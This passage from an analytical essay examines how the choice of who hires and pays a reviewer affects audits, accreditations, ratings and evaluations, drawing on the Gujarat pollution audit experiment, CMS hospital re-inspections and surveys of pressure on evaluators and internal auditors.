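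The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the factories that cut pollution were mostly the worst polluters, and they remained over the limit. The regulator's enforcement pattern probably explains why. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was less than 50% over, so moderate polluters had little to fear from an honest audit.

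The researchers estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, but warned that these numbers were far from definitive. In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors and checks on their accuracy as its general rule, according to 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the study. Neither measure deals with factories that avoid the audit altogether. About 30% of the factories in the experiment submitted no report in a typical year, whichever rules they were under.

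### Four changes at once

The experiment doesn't show which of the changes worked, because every factory under the new rules got all of them at once. The researchers thought the sample was too small to test each change separately, and they expected some to fail on their own. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could just keep the extra money. If a factory could still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with some back-checks.

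The results hint at the separate effects. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution reported by auditors under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump in the comparison group. That suggests the bonus helped, although something else might have changed at the same time. The bonus can't be the whole explanation, because auditors under the new rules had reported higher pollution than the comparison group from the start of the first year. The evidence that back-checks matter independently is weaker. Auditors working under the old rules became more accurate if one of their clients had recently been back-checked, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

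Researchers can change the rules of a laboratory market one or two at a time. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, varied who had the power to hire and fire the auditor. They could measure breaches of independence directly, which is rarely possible in a real audit. When investors held the power instead of managers, the proportion of breaches fell significantly. The total gains in the market also rose, so investors were not simply benefiting at someone else's expense.

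*Realigning Auditors' Accountability* (Mayhew, Obermire and Hurley, 2018) tested an arrangement closer to the Gujarat rules. An independent third party hired auditors at random and told them explicitly that they were working for the investors. Audit quality was significantly higher than in markets where managers did the hiring, even though random hiring gives auditors no commercial reward for good work. Quality rose further when the third party favoured accurate auditors. This supports the idea that assignment and pay for accuracy each improve audit quality, but the first comparison changed both who hired the auditors and whom they were told to serve.

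Professional auditors seem to respond in the same direction. *Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* reports an experiment with 81 auditors in eastern China, who showed more independence when a regulator appointed the auditor. However, the experiment used a questionnaire, and auditors may be less independent with a real client.

Taking the hiring power away from management may also be hard in practice. Since 2002, American law has required that the board members on a company's audit committee, not its managers, hire the auditor. The working paper *Auditor Hiring Control* presents data suggesting that managers are still involved in the choice. In a laboratory, the experimenter can exclude them from it.

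### Paying reviewers to be accurate

The Gujarat auditors who invented readings must have known they were doing it. But bias can also be unconscious, and paying for accuracy may not remove that kind. Moore and colleagues tested whether it does in their 2010 experiments.

The first experiment tested 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each auditor read five cases to which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. Both rates were low, perhaps because the cases were deliberately doubtful and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". In many real audits, auditors would have less warning about bias and more reason to please the client.

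Some of the auditors worked out their own figure before considering the company's, while others first decided whether to accept the company's figure. The order made no detectable difference. An independent first estimate could still have a small benefit, but this result is a reason not to rely on it alone.

For the next experiment, the researchers recruited 112 members of the public and put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each of them. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the experimenters a private valuation. They earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the figure eight accounting and finance professors had agreed on, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

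Advisers underestimated how much their role had affected their valuations. Those working for buyers thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. It made no significant difference whether advisers received a flat fee, a payment linked to the client's result or the chance of future business. But the experiment had only 56 advisers across six groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

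A third experiment, with another 112 people, paid every adviser a flat fee and varied how well they knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them and some chatted with them first. Sellers' advisers again gave higher private valuations than buyers' advisers, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Advisers who never met their clients favoured them somewhat less than the others did, but the difference could have been due to chance.

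Paying for accuracy seems to have helped in Gujarat but not to have removed the bias in the laboratory. The laboratory prize was only $3, while the Gujarat auditors stood to gain or lose thousands of rupees, but the difference in task probably matters more. An auditor who wants to match a back-check can measure the smoke properly, but an adviser who sincerely overvalues a company doesn't know what to correct. Judging whether a safety team has enough people is more like valuing a company, at least until someone has recorded how long the work takes.

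### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

Some American states can detain sex offenders after their sentences end if they are likely to reoffend. Psychologists testify for both sides, and their risk scores tend to favour the side that hired them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that court records alone can't explain why. Lawyers may be choosing experts who already agree with them, or experts may be shifting their opinions after being hired.

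Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, separated these explanations by deceiving 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. The experts received two days of training on two standard risk tests and returned weeks later for what they thought was real consulting work, at $400 for the day. The researchers told each expert, at random, that they were working for either the defence or the prosecution. Each expert first met a lawyer who made mildly partisan remarks and hinted at more work, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. The experts then all scored the same four files.

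Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores on both sides are normally distributed, a gap that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. That is a serious bias for a court, but the defence expert would still give the higher score about 27% of the time.

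The effect depended on how much judgment the test required. On a psychopathy checklist, which includes items such as whether someone is "glib", prosecution experts scored offenders about three points higher out of 40 than defense experts did. On a more structured test, the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four cases, according to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), a repost of a forensic psychology blog. Scores varied widely within each side. In one case, prosecution experts' checklist scores ranged from about 12 to 35. In research settings, two experts scoring the same person usually come within two points of each other, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. When reviewers differ this much, a commissioner who can choose among them has little need to influence any of them to get a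 preferred result.

Random assignment rules out selection by lawyers as the cause of the gap. The experiment doesn't show whether the money, the hint of future work or the lawyer's remarks produced the gap, because every expert got all three. It also had no neutral group, so it can't show whether one side's experts moved further than the other's.

### Newer results, including failures

More recent experiments on credibility assessments, in which psychologists judge whether a witness's account is genuine, have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave an ambiguous case of alleged child abuse to 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany. Each participant read a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, then rated the allegation's credibility from 0 to 100.

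The ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups, but this is weak evidence of no effect. The researchers had planned for 206 participants and couldn't find enough qualified people. Among those using the ordinary method, the average ratings were also in the expected order, at 28 for the victim's side, 24 for the court and 22 for the defence. Ratings were low in every group, perhaps because German experts must rule out other explanations before they call an account credible. That standard may leave less room for partisanship.

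The side participants worked for did affect which evidence they considered most important. Those working for the defence put more weight on points against the witness than those working for the victim's lawyer did. Half of the participants had filled in a worksheet comparing each piece of evidence with several competing explanations, but this made no significant difference. Earlier teams had also tried to correct the bias. One induced it with partisan letters, then found that asking people to consider both sides did not remove it. Another used the same letters but couldn't produce the bias.

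The case for changing who hires the reviewer is therefore stronger than the case for telling reviewers to be careful. The size of the bias is much less certain, since it was very large among factory auditors who competed on price and faced few checks, but small or undetectable among German psychologists who had read a letter.

### When the commissioner has already decided

These experiments show that who chooses and pays a reviewer can change what the reviewer reports, which is hard to establish from ordinary records. They provide much less evidence about what happens when the commissioner is already committed to a decision, because the researchers fixed the question, the evidence and the standard in advance. A factory in Gujarat could not ask its auditor to leave out the dirtiest chimney, and no lawyer in the forensic experiment could withhold part of a file. A manager who has decided to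 shrink a team might accept a randomly assigned reviewer but ask only whether the new structure is "consistent with industry practice".

None of these experiments varied how committed the commissioner was. The third experiment by Moore and colleagues comes closest to testing this. After stating a value for the company publicly, buyers and sellers also gave private valuations and were paid for accuracy. Sellers valued the company at $18.4 million and buyers at $11.0 million. People who order a review to confirm their position may therefore sincerely expect it to agree with them. But everyone in the experiment had both a stake in the price and a public position to defend, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

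A better test would have some managers announce a staffing cut before a review and others wait until afterwards. Both groups would receive the same critical report, and researchers would count how many managers in each group changed their plans. Students could play the managers in a laboratory, though they would have no budget or reputation at risk. Few organisations would let a researcher decide at random when they commit to cutting safety staff.

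In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became more truthful about factories of all kinds, but the factories that cleaned up were mainly the dirtiest ones, which were likely to face a heavy penalty after a bad report. If nobody can penalise a commissioner for ignoring a bad report, a more honest reviewer may not change the decision at all.

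## What second inspections reveal about the first

Researchers can rarely assign reviewers at random, but they can also use ordinary records to judge how far to trust a reviewer. They can compare the reviewer's verdict with an independent later check, as in the Gujarat back-checks, or compare verdicts before and after a change in who pays. The fullest example of the first method comes from the United States, where state inspectors spent decades re-inspecting hospitals that private accreditors had just visited.

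### Who inspects the hospitals, and who pays

To receive Medicare payments, a hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions. It can have the state's inspection agency check this or pay a private accreditor approved by CMS. Accreditation lasts up to three years. According to CMS, four accreditors covered 3,509 hospitals in the 2021 fiscal year, and one of them, the Joint Commission, accredited 83% of these. Hospitals can switch accreditors, but because one is so dominant, accreditors probably compete less for clients than the Gujarat auditors did.

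Some accreditors also sell consulting, including mock inspections, to hospitals they accredit. CMS asked for views on this practice in 2018 and received 128 comments, according to its final rule, *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026). About half the commenters, mostly accreditors and their consulting clients, saw no conflict of interest. Others worried that an accreditor might overlook problems to make its consulting seem effective, or exaggerate them to sell more of it. CMS had also found two inspectors who worked for a facility their own accreditor was accrediting.

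A 1972 law required the government to check the Joint Commission's hospital inspections and report to Congress every year. CMS later extended the checks to other accreditors and other kinds of facility. State inspectors visited within 60 days of the accreditor's inspection, without knowing what it had found. In fiscal 2019 they visited 99 hospitals, about 3% of those accredited. When they found a serious deficiency, CMS stopped recognising the hospital's accreditation and put the hospital under state supervision until it had fixed the problem.

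A deficiency counts as serious if a hospital breaches one of Medicare's conditions, such as infection control, badly enough to endanger patients or substantially limit the hospital's ability to provide adequate care. The accreditor gets credit for noticing the same problem as the state, even if it called the problem minor. But if the state finds four serious deficiencies and the accreditor noticed only three, CMS counts the whole inspection as a miss. The disparity rate is the share of all re-inspections that count as misses.

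### How much the accreditors missed

The disparity rate for hospitals was 42% in fiscal 2019 and 45% in the first five months of fiscal 2020, when state inspectors reached only 40 hospitals before the pandemic stopped the programme. These are the latest published rates, and they were more than five years old when CMS released them in September 2025.

Hospitals with nothing serious to miss lower this rate, as in the example from the Medicare regulations. The table gives the 2019 figures for every kind of facility in the sample. The last column, calculated from CMS's counts, covers only the facilities where the state found something serious.

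| Facility | Re-inspected | State found a serious deficiency | Accreditor missed at least one | Disparity rate | Misses as a share of deficient facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
| Small rural ("critical access") hospitals | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 86% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
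| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |

Accreditors missed something at 88% of the deficient facilities among both hospitals and home health agencies. The disparity rate makes them seem five times better at inspecting home health agencies, but that rate is low because the state rarely found anything serious there. One reason is that these agencies treat patients at home and have no building to inspect.

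An accreditor that never found anything would have had a disparity rate of 48% for hospitals in 2019, only slightly worse than the actual 42%. The all-or-nothing rule makes the accreditors look more like rubber stamps than they were. State inspectors cited hospitals 99 times under the four most common headings (physical environment, infection control, patients' rights and governing body), and the accreditors caught nearly half of those problems, missing 52. An inspector with an even chance of catching each of a hospital's three problems would miss at least one 87.5% of the time, which is almost exactly the figure for hospitals in the table.

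GAO's *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004) found that the Joint Commission had failed to identify most of the hospitals where state inspectors found deficiencies. The sample covered 500 hospitals inspected from 2000 to 2002, AAPC reported at the time, and the commission had missed 169 of 241 serious deficiencies, or 70%. Its president replied that the hospitals had met 98% of Medicare's requirements, according to American Medical News (2004). But an inspector who approved everything would also have been right about 98% of the requirements, so that figure doesn't show that the commission could detect deficiencies. The president made a better point in adding that the commission had since introduced a new inspection process. Even so, the disparity rate was 46% by fiscal 2016, up from 38% and 39% in earlier years, according to Plunkett's *Increased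 CMS Oversight Puts Pressure on AOs to Spot Problems*.

### The accreditors' objections

Accreditors and hospitals object that the two inspections happen at different times. A hospital can change a good deal in 60 days, so the problems found at the second inspection may not have existed when the accreditor visited. CMS tries to allow for this in its regulation by counting a deficiency only if it is reasonable to conclude that it existed at the first visit.

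Changes between inspections are a weak explanation for why accreditors missed problems with the physical environment, the most common failing. Three-quarters of the citations in this category in 2019 and 2020 concerned fire safety, and the items that accreditors missed most often included fire barriers and sprinklers. A wall that lacked a proper fire barrier in March very likely lacked one in January. Timing is a more convincing explanation for infection control or patients' rights, because staff behaviour can change in a week. Over the two years, accreditors missed 48% of citations for the physical environment, 57% for infection control and 63% for patients' rights, which is the order one would expect if timing explained some of the misses. But the last two groups had only about 20 citations each, and those subjects also leave more to an inspector's judgment.

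The Joint Commission's *Understanding CMS Validation Surveys and Disparity Rates* makes two further points in words CMS also uses. The first, that a high rate does not necessarily mean an accreditor did badly, is fair. In 2020 the commission had a disparity rate of 100% for psychiatric hospitals, based on five visits, although it had found some of the same problems as the state at all five. The second, that small samples may produce higher rates, is only half right, because they may also produce lower ones. CMS compares 12 misses in 77 inspections (16%) with 12 misses in 38 (32%), but halving a sample would normally halve the number of misses too. If the 99 hospitals in the 2019 sample are treated as a random sample, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. A rate with that margin can still show a serious problem, but it is not precise enough to rank accreditors.

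The state inspectors may also be wrong. Several organisations told CMS that inspectors in different states apply the same rules differently. Even if every state citation is correct, the comparison shows only what the accreditors missed. It doesn't show that the state would have done better in their place, because CMS gives accreditors no credit for problems they found and the state did not. If the state inspectors also missed half of what the accreditors found, neither group would be better than the other. CMS holds both sets of findings, so it could improve the comparison with little effort by also publishing how many of the accreditors' findings the state missed.

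### Lenience, error and lack of skill

An inspector can miss a faulty sprinkler because they want to please the hospital, are unlucky, or don't know what a faulty sprinkler looks like. Changing who pays inspectors might reduce lenience, but it wouldn't help an inspector who needs training. The disparity rate can't distinguish these causes because it counts missed problems but not false citations. A careless inspector would probably sometimes cite a hospital for a problem it doesn't have, while a lenient one would rarely do so.

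Other evidence from CMS suggests that lenience is part of the explanation. When its staff read accreditors' reports, they sometimes found that the inspector had documented a serious problem but classed it as a lesser one. These inspectors had noticed the problem, though some may have misunderstood the categories. The classification matters most at a facility's first inspection under a programme, when the accreditor must refuse accreditation if it finds a serious deficiency. The disparity rate would not reveal these misclassifications, because the accreditor gets credit for the finding however it classes it.

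CMS found further evidence of poor method when its observers accompanied accreditors on 30 inspections in 17 states between June 2018 and August 2019. Some accreditors kept to a strict timetable even when they found something that needed investigating. Some used yes-or-no checklists where state inspectors would have looked further, and some seem to have accepted a hospital's word without checking it. Frequent briefings with managers took time the accreditors needed to watch care and interview people. CMS also examined 22 applications from accreditors and found nine cases in which the accreditor had not reviewed enough records.

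These faults could come from poor training, but short visits and friendly briefings are also cheaper for the accreditor and more pleasant for the client. An organisation can be lenient through the procedures it chooses, even if every inspector is honest and follows them. Retraining the inspectors would not help much in that case.

CMS's other performance measures were no better at finding the cause. Until 2020, it scored accreditors on tasks such as sending letters on time and keeping accurate inspection schedules. Their quarterly averages ranged from 85% to 99% from 2017 to 2019, and CMS began retiring the measures because the scores were so high. It later acknowledged that the measures were administrative and did not assess how well accreditors inspected. Power's account of auditing would predict this combination of high scores for paperwork and poor results on the work itself.

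### The end of the second inspection

In February 2024 CMS proposed to keep the re-inspections and add direct observation, in which officials accompany the accreditor's inspectors and assess their work. The American Hospital Association (2024) asked CMS to move to observation, to spare hospitals the disruption of a second visit, and the California Hospital Association (2024) suggested phasing out the re-inspections. The National Center for Health Research welcomed observers but thought it important to keep a full inspection about 60 days later.

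The hospitals largely got their way. The final rule of June 2026, which takes effect a year later, drops the re-inspections and the old disparity rate. CMS accepted that two full inspections within 60 days were a burden, and argued that observation gives a more accurate picture of how an accreditor works. The new measure is a "process disparity rate". If the accreditor should have examined *E* of Medicare's conditions and the observers saw it examine *O*, the rate is

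(*E* − *O*) / *E*.

An accreditor that examined 75 conditions out of 100 would have a rate of 25%. CMS will average the results for each accreditor's programme, and an accreditor that scores badly must submit a plan of correction, which CMS will publish.

The new rate measures whether inspectors looked for deficiencies, but not whether they found the ones present. Observers can report deficiencies they notice, and CMS can act on them, but these deficiencies don't count toward the rate. Observation has an advantage over re-inspection because it can show why an inspector missed something. CMS first proposed using both methods, which would have worked well together.

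People also tend to work more carefully when someone is watching. CMS had worried that accreditors would send their best teams to observed inspections, and was reassured when it rarely saw the same inspectors twice. But an ordinary team may also try harder when observed, and in the pilot the accreditors knew in advance which inspections CMS would observe. The new rule requires surprise visits, but CMS says it may have to relax this requirement because getting two teams to the same hospital at the same time is so hard. The Gujarat auditors, by contrast, finished their work before they could know whether anyone would check it.

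When CMS announced the rule, its administrator, Mehmet Oz, asked who watches the watchmen and answered, "we do" (CMS, 2026). That fairly describes the new system, in which officials will watch the inspectors but will no longer routinely re-inspect the hospitals. State agencies still investigate complaints, and made 3,266 such visits to hospitals in fiscal 2021. Those visits are useful, but because they follow complaints, they can't show how often accreditors miss problems in general.

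The rule also restricts some of the consulting that accreditors may sell, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *CMS Issues Final Rule to Strengthen Oversight of Health Care Accrediting Organizations*. CMS had proposed to ban such consulting before a facility's first inspection, in the 12 months before a repeat inspection, and in response to complaints. Less consulting may well make accreditors less lenient, but without the re-inspections it will be hard to tell whether the restrictions make hospital inspections stricter.

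### What happens when clients can go elsewhere

Three studies of other industries come closer to isolating lenience, although none had a second inspection to compare with the first. Instead, they test whether verdicts vary with something that should not affect an honest reviewer.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private testing stations. Drivers want to pass, and the stations had limited freedom to compete on price, so lenience was one of the few things they could offer. Stations with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars. They were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they had failed, as expected if competition encourages lenience.

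Lack of skill probably doesn't explain this pattern, because a mechanic doesn't become less competent when another garage opens nearby. But the number of competitors wasn't random, since stations cluster in places where the cars and drivers may differ, and statistical adjustments can account only for recorded differences. The study is good evidence that competition encourages lenience in a market like this one, where the customer wants a pass and the pollution harms other people. It doesn't show that competition makes reviewers worse when the client really wants to know the answer.

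### Which auditors report fewer violations

Large brands often rely on auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits to see what predicted the number of violations an auditor reported. Auditors reported fewer when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer if they had visited the factory before, or if the audit team was less experienced, less trained or all male.

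This study finds signs of both lenience and lack of skill in the same records. The effect of training suggests that some auditors overlook violations because they don't know how to find them. The effect of payment is harder to explain by lack of skill. The results of repeat visits are ambiguous, since an auditor may become friendlier with the managers, stop noticing familiar problems, or return to a factory that has improved. Comparing returning auditors with new ones at the same stage in a factory's history would help rule out improvement, but would not show whether the returning auditors had become friendlier or stopped noticing problems.

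Lenient auditing may not explain the payment result. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from those whose buyers pay, perhaps because they choose to pay when they are confident of passing. Nobody reinspected the factories to count violations, so a short list could mean a lenient auditor or a good factory. The Gujarat experiment avoided both problems.

### Bond ratings before and after the issuer paid

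A credit rating is an agency's estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay. Rating agencies originally charged investors, but later began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Standard & Poor's made this change for corporate bonds in 1974, a few years after its rival Moody's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the gap between the two dates as a natural experiment. They compared the two agencies' ratings of 797 bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

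While Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. Both agencies were rating the same bonds, so a general improvement in borrowers' credit quality can't explain why the gap closed. S&P might have changed its methods that year for an unrelated reason, but that would probably have affected its ratings of all bonds. The increase was confined to bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer.

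The study shows that payment affected the ratings, but not which ratings were right. S&P may have been too harsh while investors paid, or it may have become too generous afterwards. Finding out would require a later check, such as counting how many bonds with each rating defaulted, which takes many years and many bonds.

### When a regulator inspects the auditors

In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Congress created it in 2002 after the collapse of Enron. Its inspectors examine a selection of each firm's audits and assess whether the auditor had gathered enough evidence to support its opinion when it signed.

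The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found in its 2024 inspections that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in about 39% of the audits it examined, down from 46% the year before. At the four largest American firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. The board chooses most of these audits because they are riskier, so the figures probably overstate how often auditors fall short in general. A poor audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong, since an auditor can approve accurate accounts without checking them properly.

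The figures are also weak evidence of motive. An auditor who gathers too little evidence may be protecting a client, or may lack the time or expertise to do more. The lower rate at the largest firms could reflect better training and more staff, or clients with better records. The fall since 2023 could reflect a real improvement, a different selection of audits or more lenient inspectors. To rule out leniency, someone would have to re-inspect a sample of the PCAOB's inspections.

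## What reviewers say about pressure to change findings

Second inspections can show that a reviewer missed something, but rarely why. Researchers have also asked reviewers directly whether anyone pressed them to change their findings. *You Want Me to Do WHAT?* (Morris and Clark, 2013) reports a survey of randomly sampled members of the American Evaluation Association, the professional body for people who evaluate programmes and policies. *Die Beeinflussung in der Evaluationstätigkeit in der Schweiz* (Pleger and Sager, 2016) describes a similar survey in Switzerland. For *Evaluation under contract* (LSE GV314 Group and Page, 2014), a team of students and staff at the London School of Economics questioned academics who had evaluated policies for the British government.

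Two more surveys cover internal auditors, who examine their own employer. Larry Rittenberg and Patricia Miller surveyed heads of internal audit in North America for the research foundation of the Institute of Internal Auditors. The institute also asked auditors worldwide about pressure, and Rittenberg analysed the answers in *Ethics and Pressure*.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
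| Morris and Clark | 37% of more than 2,500 American evaluators | Has a key stakeholder ever pressed you to misrepresent findings? | 42% yes |
| Pleger and Sager | 33% of 473 members of the Swiss evaluation society | Has anyone ever tried to influence you, in the negative sense? | 50% yes (61 of 123) |
| LSE GV314 Group | 57% of 357 academics in Britain | Did the commissioner ask for substantial changes to the findings of your latest report? | 52% yes |
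| Rittenberg and Miller | 494 North American heads of internal audit | Has anyone directed you to omit or modify an important finding? | 55% yes |
| Rittenberg | 10,055 internal auditors worldwide | Has anyone directed you to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding? | 23% yes, 11% preferred not to answer |

### How common the pressure is

The rates differ partly because the surveys used different questions. The British question covered every substantial request, including those that improved the report, but only on one project. The American evaluators could report on their whole careers, but counted only pressure to misrepresent findings.

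Among heads of internal audit worldwide, 29% reported such an instruction, about half the North American rate, though Rittenberg considers that the worldwide survey corroborates the North American one. People who had been pressured may have been more likely to answer the North American survey. Miller describes it as a "flash survey", and neither Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015) nor Journal of Accountancy's *"Pervasive" pressure challenges internal audit's objectivity* (2015) gave a response rate. The worldwide survey can't have a meaningful one, because the institute circulated an open link through newsletters and social media. Rittenberg suspects that many of those who preferred not to answer had felt pressure, which would bring the worldwide total to about a third.

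The share of evaluators who have ever faced pressure is a poor guide to how likely it is in any one review. If every American evaluator had completed 20 evaluations, each with the same independent chance of pressure, a chance of only 2.7% would be enough for 42% of them to have faced it at least once. But only about a quarter of that group would have faced it more than once, whereas the survey found that 70% had. The equivalent figures were 49% in Germany and 90% in Switzerland, according to Social Science Space's *Prone to Pressure* (2016). Pressure therefore seems to fall mostly on some evaluators, perhaps because they have had longer careers, work for more political clients or are quicker to recognise it.

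### Pressure before the work begins

*Are some countries more prone to pressure evaluators than others?* (Pleger, Sager and colleagues, 2017) compared surveys from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. In all four countries, the commissioner was the most frequent source of pressure. Commissioners also have the most opportunities to apply it, since they write the terms of reference.

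The British survey suggests that those terms matter more than anything that happens later. When academics set the research questions, 23% said their report supported the policy, compared with 50% when the government set them and 57% when the two worked together. The LSE GV314 Group found no comparable effect from later pressure. One interviewee said the department had more or less told the team at the start to show that the programme was cost-effective. Another academic said officials had replaced the entire sample of case studies with one that favoured people sympathetic to the policy. A third could not compare the government's scheme with a realistic control group.

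These percentages don't prove that officials wrote questions to get a favourable answer. Departments may set precise questions for policies they know well and have good reason to believe in, and leave the questions open for policies already in trouble. But the interviews show that some officials did steer research through its design. A tight budget can have a similar effect, because it may rule out a controlled comparison and leave only the opinions of people who run the programme, which tend to be more flattering. Of the academics surveyed, 47% thought cost played too large a role in the government's choice of research.

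Executives also influence what internal audits cover. In the North American survey, 49% of heads of audit said they had been told to stay out of high-risk areas, and 32% said they had been told to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody.

### Pressure on the draft

Swiss evaluators reported requests to reword individual judgments more often than any other form of pressure, and requests to make the results look worse least often. The pressure was often subtle, as when commissioners hinted at how other evaluators would have done the work, chose or excluded interviewees, or delayed the evaluation by repeatedly revising questionnaires and drafts. Some cut whole sections or refused to publish. One evaluator pointed out that a commissioner who can block publication, as Swiss federal contracts allow, has less reason to interfere with the text. A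 report may therefore be left unaltered but never reach outside readers, which could also happen when outsiders assess AI developers under similar terms.

One British academic described an official who demanded extra figures four days before the final report, expecting them to make the programme look good. When they didn't, the official wanted them removed. The academic refused, and the department's team emailed and telephoned four or five times a day. In the end the figures were removed from the executive summary, which is the part busy readers are most likely to see.

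Pressure seldom came from the government as a whole. Academics often found the officials who managed research to be allies, and had more trouble with those responsible for the policy. Only 4% agreed that ministers would act on research that contradicted their views. Departments also invited people who ran a programme to the meetings that oversaw its evaluation. One academic found it hard to discuss criticism openly in front of people whose livelihoods depended on the programme.

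Internal auditors can come under pressure from their own department. Among those who reported pressure, heads of audit most often named the chief executive (38%), but junior staff most often named the audit department itself (44%). Rittenberg suggests that some inexperienced auditors raise unimportant points or explain their points badly. Their managers may also have been passing on pressure from above. Some heads of audit named the board (12%) or its audit committee (6%), which are supposed to protect them. The penalties for resisting were mostly social. A third reported being excluded from meetings, while 1% reported a pay cut.

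### Boeing's own certifiers

Some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, check aircraft designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of them said they had experienced "undue pressure", according to a congressional investigation's final report cited by The New Daily (2020). The committee chairs, DeFazio and Larsen, added that 29% of respondents worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. More than 500 employees had responded by late November 2016.

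Respondents named workload and schedule as major causes of pressure, according to Business Insider, so some may have felt pressure without anyone asking them for a particular finding. More than 80% were confident they could address concerns about pressure. But Boeing ran the survey itself, and employees who are afraid to report pressure may also be afraid to admit it on a company questionnaire. Congress got the results from an individual rather than through Boeing's formal release of documents, BloombergQuint reported.

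The survey covered several airliners, so it can't show that pressure on certifiers caused the two crashes of the 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that at least one authorised representative had asked about repeated activation of MCAS, the flight-control software that pushed the nose down in both accidents. Boeing still assumed that pilots would keep control. The FAA later sent Boeing two letters of investigation, in June 2019 and March 2020, about possible undue pressure on the unit that did the certification work, according to Claims Journal (2020).

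### How often reviewers give way

American evaluators thought pressure had led to misrepresentation in 16% of episodes. In nearly 40%, they believed the person applying the pressure was knowingly asking for misrepresentation. Evaluators were least satisfied with the outcome when someone had changed a report without their consent.

Of the 89 academics in Britain whose commissioner had asked for changes, 74% compromised, 20% made the changes and 5% refused. Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn (2022), in *Don't you forget about me*, put a similar question to American clients. Of the 30 who answered, 70% recalled a compromise, 27% said the evaluators had not made the changes and one person said they had. Clients reported refusals more often, but the two groups come from different countries, so this only hints that reviewers and clients see the same negotiation differently. A "compromise" could also mean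 anything from softening a word to leaving out a finding.

The British academics who made every change their commissioner requested were the least likely to produce a supportive report (two out of 13, compared with 46% of those whose commissioner asked for nothing). The LSE team took the lack of any link between requests and supportive reports as a sign that academics had held firm on substance. But departments have more reason to ask for changes when a draft is critical, and a very critical draft could become a mildly critical report and still count as unsupportive. To measure the effect of the requests, someone would have to compare the drafts with the published versions.

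### Improvement or distortion

Some requests for changes make a report better, because clients know things about a programme that an outsider may have missed, and reviewers make mistakes. *How to Manage Pressure to Change Reports* (2019) argues that evaluators must not distort their findings but should not be above criticism.

Schmidli and colleagues asked clients about requests that could improve an evaluation and requests that could harm it. All 25 who answered the question had discussed with evaluators how to improve the quality of the work. But of 27 clients, 17 had asked for changes to the wording of judgments, eight had asked evaluators to leave something out and seven had wanted a more positive presentation. Clients who had been dissatisfied with an evaluation were more likely to have made potentially harmful requests, but most of them complained of poor quality, so some may have been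 right to object. No client recalled an evaluator accusing them of applying pressure. The researchers sent more than 55,000 emails and got 62 usable cases, so these proportions may not hold for clients in general.

Schmidli and colleagues use three questions to separate improvement from distortion, taken from a model that Pleger and Sager developed in *Betterment, undermining, support and distortion* (2018). Is the client aware of influencing the reviewer? Would the change lower the quality of the evaluation? Would it violate scientific standards? The more often the answer is yes, the more destructive the influence, and the question about standards matters most.

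Suppose a staffing review concludes that a team cannot cover night shifts. If the manager points out that the reviewer overlooked two part-time employees, correcting the calculation improves the report. If the manager instead asks the reviewer, without new evidence, to write that the team "may find nights challenging", the change hides the finding. It misleads readers whether or not the manager is aware of this, though that awareness matters for judging the manager. Many Swiss evaluators thought that commissioners interfered because they knew too little about research methods, not because they meant to distort anything.

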